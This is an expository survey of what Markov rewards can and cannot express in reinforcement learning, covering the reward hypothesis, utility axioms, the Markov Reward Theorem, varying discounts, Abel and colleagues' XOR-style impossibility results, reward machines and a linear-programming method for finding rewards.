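# What Markov rewards cannot express, and what reward machines add

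## Rewards, policies and what it means to express a task

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. A reward is a number the agent receives after each action, so any task set for the agent has to be expressed in these numbers. In the usual set-up, each reward may depend only on the latest step, meaning where the agent was, what it did and where it ended up. Such a reward is called Markov, after the mathematician Andrey Markov. Markov rewards can express only some tasks. Reward machines, which are small automata that keep track of earlier events and set rewards accordingly, can express more, though still not all.

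### The parts of a decision problem

A delivery robot works in a building with three rooms in a row: kitchen, hall, office. It starts in the hall, and at each step it can go left or right. The rooms are the states and the two moves are the actions. For every state and action, there is a probability of landing in each possible next state. An environment consists of the states, actions, transition probabilities and a start state, but no reward. Adding a reward and a discount factor (explained below) makes it a Markov decision process, or MDP. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021), which began the systematic study of what Markov rewards can express, counts the discount factor as part of the environment instead.

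The word "Markov" in MDP describes the transitions, in which the next state depends only on the current state and action. Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto, in *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a chapter of their standard textbook, treat this as a restriction on the state rather than on the process, so the state must include everything about the past that affects the future. If the robot's state is only the room it is in, the state leaves out whether the robot has been to the kitchen. The designer's problem therefore depends on whether they are allowed to add that fact to the state.

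A policy is a rule for choosing actions. A stationary policy chooses based only on the current state, using the same rule at every step. It is deterministic if it assigns one action to each state, and stochastic if it assigns each action a probability. With three rooms and two actions, there are 2³ = 8 deterministic stationary policies. Following a policy produces a sequence of states and actions called a trajectory, and the finite part of it up to the present is a history. A history-based policy can depend on the whole history.

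Each trajectory has a return, the discounted sum of its rewards:

G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1 and sets how much later rewards count. Suppose γ is 0.9 and the robot starts in the kitchen. Moving into the hall gives a reward of −1, and moving from the hall into the office gives a reward of 10 and ends the run. The return is −1 + 0.9 × 10 = 8. If γ were 0.05, the same run would return −0.5, and the robot would do better to stay in the kitchen if staying gave a reward of 0. Discounting also keeps endless sums finite. For example, a reward of 1 at every step forever adds up to 1/(1 − γ), which is 10 when γ is 0.9.

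Transitions can be random. Suppose the robot tips over on the office doorsill with probability 0.2, which ends the run with a reward of 0 for that step. The return is then 8 with probability 0.8 and −1 with probability 0.2, so the expected return is 0.8 × 8 + 0.2 × (−1) = 6.2. This expected return is the value of the policy from the kitchen. Unless stated otherwise, comparing two policies means comparing their values at the start state.

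### Rewards that look back

A Markov reward is a function of the current transition, R(s, a, s′), where s is the state, a is the action and s′ is the next state. Some authors let it depend only on the state, or on the state and the action, but the difference rarely matters here. A history-dependent reward depends on the whole sequence of states and actions so far.

The running example in *Reward Machines* (Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues, 2020) is an errand in which a robot fetches coffee and then brings it to an office. In the three-room building, the step from the hall into the office should give a reward of 1 if the robot has been to the kitchen and 0 if it has not. A Markov reward over rooms gives the same reward in both cases, because the transition is the same. No deterministic stationary policy over rooms can carry out the errand from the hall either, since the robot has to turn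 left there on the way out and right on the way back. Splitting each room into two states, with coffee and without, solves both problems. There are now six states, and the reward over them is Markov.

*Hierarchical Reward Design from Language* (2026) gives a general version of the coffee example. Two different subtasks end in the same state, and the designer wants a different follow-up after each. A reward that depends only on the current state and action is the same whichever subtask came before, so it cannot favour the right follow-up in both cases.

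Abel and colleagues give three reasons for sticking to Markov rewards. First, these rewards match an idea common in economics, biology and computer science, that a number can represent the immediate worth of a state of affairs. Second, they are the standard in the field. Third, rewards on histories are hard to learn because there are so many histories. In the three-room building with reliable moves, a Markov reward on states and actions is a list of six numbers, while there are 1,024 possible ten-step histories from the hall, and each further step doubles the count. Markov rewards also allow the use of dynamic programming, a family of methods that computes the value of a state from the values of its neighbours and relies on rewards that do not depend on earlier steps.

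### The reward hypothesis

In 2004, Sutton named the field's working assumption the reward hypothesis and gave it its usual wording. In the textbook version, "all of what we mean by goals and purposes" can be "well thought of" as maximising "the expected value of the cumulative sum of a received scalar signal", where the signal is the reward. Sutton and Barto support the hypothesis more by example than by proof. A walking robot gets reward in proportion to its forward motion, a can-collecting robot gets +1 per can, and a chess program gets +1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for everything else. They grant that the formulation might look limiting at first, but answer that it has proved flexible in practice. Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan (2024), however, call the hypothesis a dogma in *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning*.

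Sutton's sentence contains three claims. The first is that a goal can be expressed as a scalar, a single number per step, so speed, safety and scuffed walls all trade off against one another at some rate. The second is that these numbers should be added up, so a whole course of events is worth the sum of its steps' rewards. The third is that the quantity to maximise is the expected sum. The spread of the returns then makes no difference, and a policy that returns 13 half the time and 0 the other half beats one that always returns 6.

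Sutton's reward hypothesis does not say that the reward must be Markov. In *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2023) show that a Markov reward requires stronger assumptions than a scalar reward alone. Suppose that someone's preferences over histories satisfy the four standard axioms of rational choice, so that a utility u(h) can score every history h. The reward at each step t can then be the change in utility, u(h followed by t) − u(h). Without discounting, the intermediate terms cancel, and the rewards sum to the utility of the final history minus that of the empty one. A scalar reward whose expected sum tracks the preferences therefore follows easily from the four axioms. In general, though, this reward depends on the entire history, and a Markov reward requires a fifth axiom. One could read a hint of the Markov property into Sutton's word "received", since,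 as Bowling and colleagues note, a reward that requires complete memory may be more than any bounded agent or observer can compute, but this is only an interpretation. A proof that no Markov reward fits some task therefore bears on the hypothesis combined with the extra assumption that the reward is Markov.

### Three meanings of "this reward expresses this task"

Abel and colleagues introduce the question with two characters: Alice, who has a task in mind, and Bob, a learner who sees only the rewards she sends. This separates the task from the rewards used to convey it. *The syntax and semantics of goals* (Abel and Ho, 2026) describes the distinction in terms from linguistics, with reward as the syntax and a preference over behaviour as the meaning. A reward of 7 means nothing by itself. Doubling every reward leaves all comparisons between policies unchanged, but adding a constant can change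 them. In a maze where every step gives a reward of −1, adding 1 to every reward gives all routes a return of 0, so the learner no longer has a reason to prefer shorter routes.

So before asking whether a reward expresses a task, one has to decide which comparisons must come out right.

In the least demanding sense, a reward expresses a task if it makes the right policy optimal. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, point out that this is always possible for a single policy that is stationary and deterministic. The reward can be 1 whenever the agent does what the policy prescribes and 0 otherwise, so that following the policy earns the largest possible return. Skalse and Abate call this version of the problem rather trivial.

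Expressing a task with a reward stops being trivial once Alice would be happy with any of several policies. Abel and colleagues call this kind of task a set of acceptable policies (SOAP), in which she sorts the deterministic policies into good and bad. Under their main definition, a reward expresses the SOAP if all the good policies tie for the highest value at the start state and every bad one has a lower value. A looser definition lets the good policies differ in value, as long as each has a higher value than every bad one.

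A stronger demand is that the reward must rank all policies correctly, including the bad ones. Alice now supplies an ordering of policies, and their values have to reproduce it. Abel and colleagues motivate this with a well-known grid world that has a goal square and a fire square. Naming the best route to the goal doesn't settle whether walking into the fire is worse than never leaving the start, and most people would want to settle that. Skalse and Abate have a more practical reason. In a complex environment, such as robotics, the learner will almost never find the optimal policy, so its behavior depends on how the reward ranks the imperfect policies it does find. That seems right as a description of practice, but ranking every policy is a demanding requirement. Even the eight deterministic policies of the three-room building can be put in 40,320 strict orders, and Skalse and Abate want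 the ranking to cover the infinitely many stochastic policies too.

One can also require the reward to rank trajectories or histories correctly, rather than policies. Abel and colleagues let Alice order trajectories of some fixed length, and the returns have to match her order. This suits tasks in which it matters how the agent succeeds, such as reaching the goal safely within thirty steps or, failing that, a halfway point within twenty. However, an order over single trajectories does not always determine which policy is better, because a policy in an uncertain environment produces a probability distribution over trajectories. If Alice ranks A above B and B above C, we cannot infer from this whether she would prefer B for certain to an even chance of A or C. Bowling and colleagues therefore start from preferences over probability distributions on finite histories. They count one policy as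 at least as good as another if, from some length onwards, its distribution over histories is always at least as good.

Whether Markov rewards are expressive enough depends on which of these meanings one uses, and authors who seem to disagree have sometimes used different ones.

### Finite automata and regular languages

In the theory of computation, a finite automaton is a machine with a fixed, finite number of internal states. It reads a string one symbol at a time, and its current state and the symbol it has just read determine its next state. It accepts the string if it ends in a state marked as accepting, and rejects the string otherwise.

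Lecture notes from the University of Illinois describe an automaton with two states, q0 and q1. It starts in q0, and only q1 is accepting. Reading a 0 leaves the state unchanged, and reading a 1 switches it. On the string 010, the automaton stays in q0, moves to q1 and stays there, so it accepts. On 1001, it moves to q1, stays there for two symbols and returns to q0, so it rejects. The state is the automaton's only memory, and it records whether the number of 1s so far is odd.

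A regular language is a set of strings for which some finite automaton accepts every string in the set and no others. One example is the set of strings with an odd number of 1s. For the delivery robot, if we write c each time it enters the kitchen and o each time it enters the office, the strings in which some o comes after a c also form a regular language. Three states are enough to recognise them: no c yet, a c but no o after it, and an o after a c. The strings with exactly as many c's as o's do not form a regular language, because the difference between the two counts can outgrow any fixed number of states.

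### Four positions

The literature on what rewards can express has four main positions. The one most favourable to current practice is that a scalar Markov reward suffices if the underlying preferences meet conditions that Bowling and colleagues spell out. Skalse and Abate hold that there are real tasks that such rewards cannot express, including many with several objectives or an aversion to risk. Their earlier workshop paper was titled *The Reward Hypothesis is False*. Toro Icarte and colleagues keep the scalar reward and add finite memory in the form of a reward machine. According to *Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Reward Machines* (2025), the machine stores just enough information to make a history-dependent reward Markov again. Others would change the objective itself, and Abel and Ho list candidates, including maximising one return while holding another above a threshold, and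 ranking objectives in strict order of priority.

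## The case that a scalar Markov reward is enough

Bowling and colleagues credit the reward hypothesis to Sutton and Michael Littman, another reinforcement learning researcher, and explain why it matters. John McCarthy, a founder of artificial intelligence, defined intelligence as "the computational part of the ability to achieve goals in the world". If he was right, and if every goal amounts to maximising expected total reward, then solving reinforcement learning is enough to build AI.

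### A claim about goals and a claim about intelligence

David Silver, Satinder Singh, Doina Precup and Sutton made a separate claim about intelligence in *Reward is enough* (2021). In a passage that opens the textbook chapter *Chapter 13 Reinforcement Learning*, they hypothesise that intelligence and its abilities serve the maximisation of reward, so reward is enough to produce behaviour that shows knowledge, learning, perception, social intelligence, language, generalisation and imitation. On this view, an agent would come to perceive and to use language because doing so helps it collect more reward. Glukhov (2022), in *Reward is not enough*, denies that reward maximisation explains these abilities. Glukhov traces the idea to the calculating, self-interested person of economic theory and argues that it overlaps substantially with a radical version of behaviourism.

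Either claim could be true without the other. One well-chosen reward might produce every ability on the list even if many other goals had no reward that fits them. Or every goal might have a fitting reward even if no learner ever acquired language by maximising one. Singh and Precup therefore did not contradict themselves when they co-wrote *Reward is enough* and, in the same year, the study by Abel and colleagues that found tasks no Markov reward can express. Glukhov's objections likewise do not affect the hypothesis about goals.

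### Four axioms and a utility

Defending the hypothesis about goals requires first defining a goal without mentioning reward. Preferences over distributions of histories do this, because they rank courses of events before an environment is specified, and the environment then limits which of them can happen. Abel and colleagues had started from policies instead. Bowling and colleagues do not, because if a goal is only a desired policy, an agent achieves it just by executing that policy, which leaves very little that requires intelligence.

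The defence then relies on a theorem by the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern. The theorem assumes four axioms about lotteries, which are choices whose possible outcomes have known probabilities. Suppose Alice sends the delivery robot for coffee, and the possible outcomes are hot coffee, cold coffee and a spill.

- **Completeness.** Given any two lotteries, Alice prefers one or is indifferent. She may like an apple and a banana equally, but she may not lack a view altogether, as some philosophers think we do when we compare justice with mercy.
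- **Transitivity.** If she likes hot coffee at least as much as cold, and cold at least as much as a spill, she likes hot coffee at least as much as a spill. Her preferences cannot run in a circle.
- **Independence.** If she prefers an apple to a banana, she also prefers a coin that pays an apple on heads and chocolate on tails to an equally weighted coin that pays a banana on heads and chocolate on tails.
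- **Continuity.** If she ranks hot coffee above cold and cold above a spill, there is some probability p at which she is indifferent between cold coffee for certain and a gamble that gives hot coffee with probability p and a spill otherwise. Someone who would accept no risk of a spill, however small, for the sake of hotter coffee violates this axiom.

Independence met with more scepticism than any other axiom when the theory was new. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh (2022) defend it in *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making* with an example in which Alice chooses between two coins, and someone has already tossed the one she chose but is hiding the result. If it landed tails, she gets chocolate whichever coin she chose. If it landed heads, she prefers the apple to the other coin's prize. So she loses nothing by choosing the apple coin, and may gain.

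Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that preferences satisfy the four axioms if and only if there is a utility function such that Alice always prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility. The proof builds this function from break-even points. If hot coffee has a utility of 1 and a spill has a utility of 0, the utility of cold coffee is Alice's break-even probability for it, say 0.7. An even chance of hot or cold coffee then has a utility of 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.85, so she should be indifferent between that and an 85% chance of hot coffee with a 15% chance of a spill. Any other scale and zero point would work as well.

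The outcomes can also be whole histories, in which case the theorem assigns each history a utility. But it treats each history as a separate outcome, so a reward equal to the change in utility at each step need not be Markov.

### The fifth axiom

To get a Markov reward, Bowling and colleagues add an axiom they call temporal γ-indifference. Here t·h is the history in which the transition t happens first and the history h follows. If A is a distribution over histories, t·A is the distribution obtained by putting t before each history in A.

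The axiom relies on the fact that preferences between lotteries can be used to measure how much more someone prefers one outcome to another. Suppose Alice prefers A to B by as much as she prefers C to D. Then u(A) − u(B) = u(C) − u(D), so u(A) + u(D) = u(B) + u(C). Halving both sides gives the expected utilities of two fair coin tosses, one between A and D and the other between B and C. Alice's statement is therefore equivalent to indifference between the two tosses. If she prefers A to B by α times as much as C to D, the same steps lead to weighted coins, with probability 1/(1 + α) for A in the first toss and B in the second, and α/(1 + α) for D and C.

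Now compare two gaps: how much Alice cares whether A or B follows the transition t, and how much she would care if A or B began straight away. Temporal γ-indifference requires the former to be γ(t) times the latter, where γ(t) lies between 0 and 1 and depends on t but not on A or B. In terms of preferences alone, with ~ for indifference, the axiom reads

1/(1 + γ(t)) (t·A) + γ(t)/(1 + γ(t)) B ~ 1/(1 + γ(t)) (t·B) + γ(t)/(1 + γ(t)) A

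for all A, B and t. The case γ(t) = 1 is the easiest to picture. Say t is a minute spent waiting for a lift. Alice faces an even chance of a good delivery or a bad one, and one of the two will come with the wait in front of it. She must not mind which, however much better the good delivery is, because she is equally likely to sit through the wait either way.

The Markov Reward Theorem states that preferences satisfy all five axioms if and only if they have a utility function with u = 0 for the empty history and

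u(t·h) = r(t) + γ(t)u(h),

where r(t) is a reward that depends only on t. The proof takes a few lines. The four older axioms supply a utility, and we are free to set it to 0 for the empty history. Call the utility of t on its own r(t). Put h for A and the empty history for B in the fifth axiom. Since Alice is indifferent, the two sides have equal expected utility, and multiplying both by 1 + γ(t) leaves u(t·h) + γ(t) × 0 = r(t) + γ(t)u(h). In the other direction, any utility of this form makes u(t·h) − γ(t)u(h) equal to r(t) whatever h is, and that yields the axiom again.

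If putting t in front of two futures always shrinks the gap between their utilities by the same factor, then the utility of a future with t in front is a straight-line function of its utility without t. The line has slope γ(t) and intercept r(t).

For example, let r(t) = 2, γ(t) = 0.5, u(A) = 10 and u(B) = 4. Then u(t·A) = 2 + 0.5 × 10 = 7 and u(t·B) = 2 + 0.5 × 4 = 4, so putting t first shrinks the gap between A and B from 6 to 3. The weights in the axiom are 1/1.5 = 2/3 and 0.5/1.5 = 1/3. The left-hand mixture has utility 2/3 × 7 + 1/3 × 4 = 6, and the right-hand mixture has utility 2/3 × 4 + 1/3 × 10 = 6.

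The coffee errand fails the same check if histories record only rooms. Let A be a walk from the hall to the office and B a walk from the hall to the kitchen. Without coffee, both are worth 0. If the robot first steps from the kitchen into the hall, A becomes a delivery worth 1, while B is still worth 0. No factor γ(t) can turn the original difference of 0 into 1. Recording whether the robot is carrying coffee fixes this, as it did before.

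Applying the formula to three transitions in a row gives r(t₁) + γ(t₁)r(t₂) + γ(t₁)γ(t₂)r(t₃). This is the usual return, except that each transition has its own discount. The standard objectives of reinforcement learning are special cases. A discount of 1 everywhere gives total reward, and also covers average reward, since a policy with a higher average eventually has the higher total. A constant below 1 gives ordinary discounting, and a discount of 0 on a transition removes all later rewards, as the end of an episode does. On this account, Alice's preferences determine which objective applies, rather than the designer's convenience.

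Bowling and colleagues also give an algorithm that computes the rewards and discounts from Alice's comparisons. It sorts outcomes one or two steps long, finds their break-even points by repeated halving, and computes the discounts from those points. For a robot with three rooms and two actions, about a dozen such outcomes are enough if her preferences satisfy the axioms.

The theorem is useful to defenders of Markov reward because it holds in both directions. A critic who produces a goal that no Markov reward can express must be violating one of the axioms or one of the assumptions about what the hypothesis means, and defenders can fairly ask why a sensible goal would do so. Bowling and colleagues trace the best-known counterexamples to such violations. But the theorem also identifies exactly which goals Markov rewards cannot express, and Bowling and colleagues do not claim to have confirmed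 or refuted the hypothesis.

### Why one constant discount is not enough

The theorem lets the discount factor vary from one transition to the next, so it does not justify the usual practice of choosing a single fixed discount. The reason for allowing a varying discount comes from *Rethinking the Discount Factor in Reinforcement Learning* (Pitis, 2019). Bowling and colleagues describe this paper as the first to analyze the field's standard objectives using decision theory.

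In Pitis's example, an agent walks forever along a cliff with three parallel paths. Staying on the low path forever is worth 100, on the middle path 0 and on the high path 50. The agent can jump down one level at a time but cannot climb back up. Jumping from the middle path to the low one straight away is worth 80, and taking one more step along the middle path before jumping is worth 70. From the high path, jumping twice in a row is worth 70, and taking one more step before the two jumps is worth 60. Nothing about these values seems irrational.

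Yet no MDP with three states, one for each path, and a constant discount γ can reproduce them. An extra step on the middle path turns a future worth 80 into one worth 70, so its reward must be 70 − 80γ. An extra step on the high path turns 70 into 60, so its reward must be 60 − 70γ. With γ = 0.9, these rewards are −2 and −3. Staying on the middle path forever then has a value of −2/(1 − 0.9) = −20, and staying on the high path forever has a value of −30. Both values are wrong, and they rank the two paths in the wrong order. The order is wrong for every γ below 1, because the middle-path reward exceeds the high-path reward by 10 − 10γ, which is always positive.

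Two different discounts solve the problem. A step on the middle path gets a reward of 0 and a discount of 0.875, and a step on the high path gets a reward of 25 and a discount of 0.5. The extra steps are now worth 0.875 × 80 = 70 and 25 + 0.5 × 70 = 60, and staying on the high path forever is worth 25/(1 − 0.5) = 50.

A constant discount is enough if Alice only needs the best policy to rank first. Pitis proves that for any constant discount below 1, exactly one reward makes the best policy optimal and gives the right values both for that policy and for single-step departures from it. In the cliff example, this is the reward that put the high path below the middle one. So if Alice also needs the inferior policies in the right order, a constant discount can rank them wrongly. Pitis regards this as potentially serious, since an agent may never find the best policy.

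Pitis defines preferences over pairs of a starting state and a policy to follow from there, and assumes that these preferences do not depend on the time or on earlier history. He adds three axioms to versions of the four classic ones: two policies that generate the same course of events are equally good; a plan that Alice prefers before an action is still the one she prefers after it; and the utility of following a policy for longer and longer approaches the utility of following it forever. The result is a formula like the one in the Markov Reward Theorem, with a reward and a discount for each state and action.

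In Pitis's version, the "discount" can exceed 1. Earlier economists with similar formulas had ruled this out because repeating such a step forever would make utility grow without limit. Pitis answers that endless repetition may be impossible, just as a chess player can't keep making the same opening move. Suppose an agent on the high path has an even chance at each step of falling to the middle path, where its best option is worth 80. Let each step on the high path have a reward of 25 and a discount of 1.2. The utility U of trying to stay on the high path satisfies U = 25 + 1.2 × (0.5U + 0.5 × 80), which gives a finite value of 182.5.

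### Memorylessness and additivity

Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh replaced Pitis's extra conditions with a single axiom, memorylessness, and defined preferences over lotteries of finite trajectories instead of over policies. Under this axiom, Alice's preferences between futures don't depend on the past. If she prefers one future to another when the robot is in the hall, she does so regardless of how the robot got there.

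Memoryless preferences give something more general than an ordinary sum of rewards. Since Alice ranks futures the same way with or without a transition t in front, her utilities in the two cases can differ only in scale and zero point. Each transition therefore has two numbers, a reward r(t) and a positive multiplier m(t) on everything that follows. The multiplier can be above or below 1.

Memorylessness permits multipliers that make two options worse together even though each is better alone. Suppose a robot's morning route can go through the garden, with a reward of 2 and a multiplier of 0.1, or through the corridor, with a reward of 1 and a multiplier of 1. Both lead to the same room, and from there the afternoon is worth either 10 or 8. The garden is the better morning alone, and 10 is the better afternoon. But the garden followed by the better afternoon is worth 2 + 0.1 × 10 = 3, while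 the corridor followed by the worse afternoon is worth 1 + 8 = 9.

Under a stronger axiom, additivity, Alice's preference between two lotteries stays the same if what came before in one branch is changed in the same way in both. Every multiplier is then 1 and utility is a plain sum of rewards, so each part of a route can be optimised without regard to the others. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh also consider goals where only the final state counts. Their example is chess, in contrast to figure skating, where the judges score the whole performance. For such goals, the utility of a trajectory is a score for its last state minus a score for its first.

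Bowling and colleagues prove that temporal γ-indifference, their fifth axiom, is equivalent to additivity when γ(t) = 1 throughout, given the four older axioms. They also prove that it is equivalent to memorylessness if γ(t) may be larger than 1. They state the second result for γ(t) = 0 as well, but their proof assumes a positive discount, and the result fails at 0. If γ(t) = 0, Alice is indifferent between all futures after t, even those she would otherwise rank, which violates memorylessness. Memorylessness therefore differs from the fifth axiom as they state it in two ways. It allows γ(t) to be larger than 1, and it rules out γ(t) = 0, which represents the end of an episode.

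### The agent's goals and the designer's goals

So far, the person with the preferences and the agent receiving the reward could be the same. Bowling and colleagues call the goals in this case subjective, and the agent can work out the reward from its own observations. More often, a designer has the preferences and a separate agent does the learning. Bowling and colleagues call the designer's goals objective, and define the preferences over histories of what the designer observes. The theorem still holds, with a reward that is Markov in the designer's observations.

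This widens the defence considerably, because the designer may observe more than the agent does. If the robot senses only which room it is in, but Alice has a camera that shows whether its tray holds a cup, her reward for the coffee errand is Markov in what she observes. The robot may still need memory to earn that reward.

A varying discount makes it hard to keep the reward both scalar and Markov. Bowling and colleagues have the designer apply the discounts before sending the reward, so the agent only adds up what it receives. The number it gets at each step is r for that step multiplied by all the earlier discounts. This is still a single scalar, but when discounts vary, it depends on earlier transitions as well as the latest one. They also mention sending the reward and the discount separately, which makes each Markov but gives the agent two numbers per step. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh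 conclude more strictly that for memoryless preferences, reward alone may not be enough and the agent may also need the multiplier. If "scalar" is read strictly as one number per step, the axioms fully support a scalar Markov reward only when the discount is constant, because the designer then needs to announce it only once.

A more familiar objection is that people do not behave as the axioms require. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman, Amos Tversky and Philip Johnson-Laird documented many departures from the von Neumann–Morgenstern model, and a review of discounting research by Shane Frederick, George Loewenstein and Ted O'Donoghue found little empirical support for discounted additive utility as a description of human behaviour. Bowling and colleagues reply that having a goal is distinct from the behaviour that results from pursuing it. For example, a chess player who blunders still wants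 to win. Pitis makes a similar point about discounting, and adds that creatures with limited reasoning will inevitably violate rational standards somewhere.

The reply shows that irrational behaviour does not imply irrational goals, but not that people's goals satisfy the axioms, as the theorem assumes. It is also less convincing for someone who has understood the argument about the hidden coin, thought it over and still prefers the banana coin, because that preference is not a mistake made in pursuing a goal that satisfies the axioms.

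## Tasks about behaviour that no Markov reward captures

Bowling and colleagues state their axioms for preferences over histories. Abel and colleagues instead start from descriptions of how the agent should behave. They assume Alice knows the environment completely and ask whether any Markov reward would convey her task to Bob. For some tasks, no Markov reward does, even in an environment with two states and two actions.

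### Three kinds of task

Alice can describe the task as a set of acceptable policies, a policy order or a trajectory order. In the table, V is a policy's value at the start state, and G is the discounted return of an N-step trajectory.

| Task | What Alice supplies | When a reward realises it |
|---|---|---|
| Set of acceptable policies, equal sense | The good deterministic policies, all others being bad | All good policies have the same V, and every bad policy has a lower V |
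| Set of acceptable policies, range sense | The same | Every good policy has a higher V than every bad policy |
| Policy order | Comparisons between deterministic policies: better, worse or equal | V compares the same way for every pair she lists |
| Trajectory order | Comparisons between trajectories of N steps | G compares the same way for every pair she lists |

Both kinds of order can be partial, so Alice may leave some pairs unranked. A set of acceptable policies in the equal sense is a policy order with two tiers, so Abel and colleagues treat the equal sense as standard.

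An environment with two states, s0 and s1, and two actions, a1 and a2, shows how the equal and range senses differ. The agent alternates between the states whatever it does, so its actions affect only its rewards. π12 is the policy that takes a1 in s0 and a2 in s1, and the other three policies are named in the same way. Suppose Alice accepts every policy except π22. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 for a1 and 0 for a2 gives π11 a value of 10, π12 a value of 5.26, π21 a value of 4.74 and π22 a value of 0. This reward realises the task in the range sense.

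No Markov reward realises this task in the equal sense. π11 and π12 differ only in s1, so they tie only if both actions have the same value there. Likewise, π11 and π21 differ only in s0, so they tie only if both actions have the same value in s0. But then π22 ties with all the others.

The main negative result of Abel and colleagues is that for each of the three kinds of task, there is an environment and a task that no Markov reward realises. They make six assumptions:

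- Rewards are Markov and deterministic.
- Alice cares only about deterministic policies.
- The environment is finite.
- The discount factor belongs to the environment, so Alice cannot choose it.
- Rewards serve only to define the task, and their effect on the speed of learning does not count.
- The value at the start state, or the return in the case of trajectories, settles whether a reward realises a task.

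### A different action in each state

One example proves the result for all three kinds of task. In the two-state environment, Alice wants the agent to take a different action in each state, and she doesn't mind which action it takes in which state. The good policies are therefore π12 and π21, and the bad ones are π11 and π22. Abel and colleagues compare this to XOR, the logical operation that is true when exactly one of its two inputs is true.

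Since the agent alternates between s0 and s1, the value of πij is

V(ij) = r(s0, ai) + γr(s1, aj) + γ²r(s0, ai) + … = [r(s0, ai) + γr(s1, aj)]/(1 − γ²).

The choice in s0 affects only one term and the choice in s1 only the other. The two good policies between them use each action once in each state, and so do the two bad policies. Therefore

V(12) + V(21) = V(11) + V(22).

If both good policies were worth more than both bad ones, the left side would be larger than the right. So no reward realises the task in either the equal sense or the range sense.

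Suppose Alice gives a reward of 1 for a1 in s0 and 1 for a2 in s1, with γ = 0.9. Then π12 has a value of 10, but π21 has a value of 0, less than π11 at 5.26 and π22 at 4.74. The values of the two good policies add up to 10, and so do those of the two bad ones. Any change that raises the value of one good policy either lowers the other's or raises those of the bad ones.

For the same reason, no Markov reward captures the policy order that puts π12 and π21 above π11 and π22, or the corresponding order over two-step trajectories, whose returns are r(s0, ai) + γr(s1, aj).

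Letting Alice choose the discount factor doesn't help, because the sums match for every γ. Abel and colleagues add that no choice of transition probabilities helps either. This is easy to check in the equal sense. If both good policies are optimal and both reach s1, then both actions are optimal in both states, so π11 and π22 are optimal as well. If one good policy never reaches s1, it ties with the bad policy that takes the same action in s0.

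### Always moving in the same direction

A robot moves on a grid, and its state is the square it is on. Its task is to always move in the same direction, so four policies are acceptable: always left, right, up or down. Abel and colleagues offer this as a simple task that no Markov reward can express.

A rule from Skalse and Abate explains why. A set of policies can be the complete set of optimal policies for some reward only if there is a list of allowed actions for each state and the set consists of all the policies that keep to it. Conversely, for any such list, a reward of 0 for allowed actions and −1 for all others makes exactly those policies optimal. The rule holds because each action in each state has the same value whichever optimal policy is followed afterwards. The allowed actions are those with the highest value, and a policy can choose among them in any way and still be optimal.

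For the grid task, all four directions have to be on the list of optimal actions in every square, so a robot that goes right in one square and left in the next does as well as one that goes straight. Skalse and Abate also conclude that no Markov reward makes "play rock, paper and scissors with equal probability" the only optimal policy, because always playing rock would be optimal too.

Skalse and Abate define an optimal policy as one that is best from every state. With a single start state, the argument works only if several good policies pass through the same squares. Suppose the robot always starts in the middle of the grid and its moves never fail. A reward of 1 for heading straight away from the start, and 0 for anything else, then gives the straight runs a higher return than any other path, because the robot's square shows which way it set off. The four policies on Alice's list still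 do not beat all the others, but only because each ties with policies that differ from it in squares it never visits.

In a summary on DeepMind's website, Abel and colleagues give a version that avoids this complication. The robot starts in the corner of a grid with an obstacle in the middle and has to go all the way round, clockwise or counterclockwise. Both routes use the same squares. If a Markov reward makes both routes optimal, then both directions are optimal in every square along the way, and so is moving back and forth between two neighbouring squares forever. Whether a clockwise step is right depends on which way the robot was already going, which can't be determined from its square alone.

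### A state the agent never reaches

A separate kind of failure occurs when policies differ only in states they never visit. Abel and colleagues show this in another two-state environment, where an agent that takes a2 in s0 never reaches s1. Alice accepts only π21. But π21 and π22 both take a2 in s0 and differ only in s1, so they collect the same rewards under any reward function. Alice can still make π21 optimal by rewarding the agent for following it, as she can with any single deterministic policy, but she can't make it the only optimal policy.

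This is a much weaker objection to Markov rewards than XOR is. Alice has a practical reason to care about s1 only if the agent might end up there, perhaps because someone carries the robot into that room. In that case her description of the environment is incomplete, and she can fix it by adding a small probability of starting in s1. Rewarding the agent for following π21 then makes that policy strictly better than the other three.

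Abel and colleagues include random starts without changing the framework by adding a start state in which every action leads to the desired distribution over the original states. They also consider a stricter test, in which good policies must be better than bad ones from every state, and XOR fails it too.

### Finding a reward or showing that none exists

Alice does not have to discover these failures by trial and error. For a finite environment, Abel and colleagues give algorithms that find a suitable reward if there is one and otherwise establish that there is none. The algorithms work because a policy's value is a linear function of the rewards. For a given policy, let ρ(s, a) be the discounted number of times the agent takes action a in state s:

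ρ(s, a) = Pr(s₀ = s, a₀ = a) + γPr(s₁ = s, a₁ = a) + γ²Pr(s₂ = s, a₂ = a) + …

Here the subscripts denote time steps. The policy's value is the sum of R(s, a)ρ(s, a) over all states and actions. With γ = 0.9, an agent following π12 in the XOR environment makes 5.26 discounted visits to s0, always taking a1, and 4.74 to s1, always taking a2. The value of π12 is therefore 5.26 × r(s0, a1) + 4.74 × r(s1, a2).

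Alice can compute the visits from the environment, so only the rewards are unknown. Each requirement that one policy be worth more than another is then a linear inequality in the rewards. A linear program, which maximises a linear quantity subject to linear constraints, can handle many of these inequalities.

Comparing the good policies with every bad one would still take too long. Four states and three actions give 3⁴ = 81 deterministic policies, and ten states give 59,049. The algorithm for acceptable policies therefore uses only what Abel and colleagues call the fringe, which consists of the bad policies that differ from some good policy in exactly one state. It has four steps:

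1. Compute the visits for every good policy and every fringe policy.
2. Require all the good policies to have equal value.
3. Require every fringe policy to be worth less than the good ones by at least a margin ε.
4. Find the rewards that make ε as large as possible. If ε is positive, return those rewards. Otherwise, return the answer that no reward exists.

The program needs the margin because a reward of 0 everywhere would satisfy the constraints if ties were allowed. It also needs a cap on the size of the rewards, which the published pseudocode does not show. Without a cap, doubling every reward would double ε, so ε would have no largest value.

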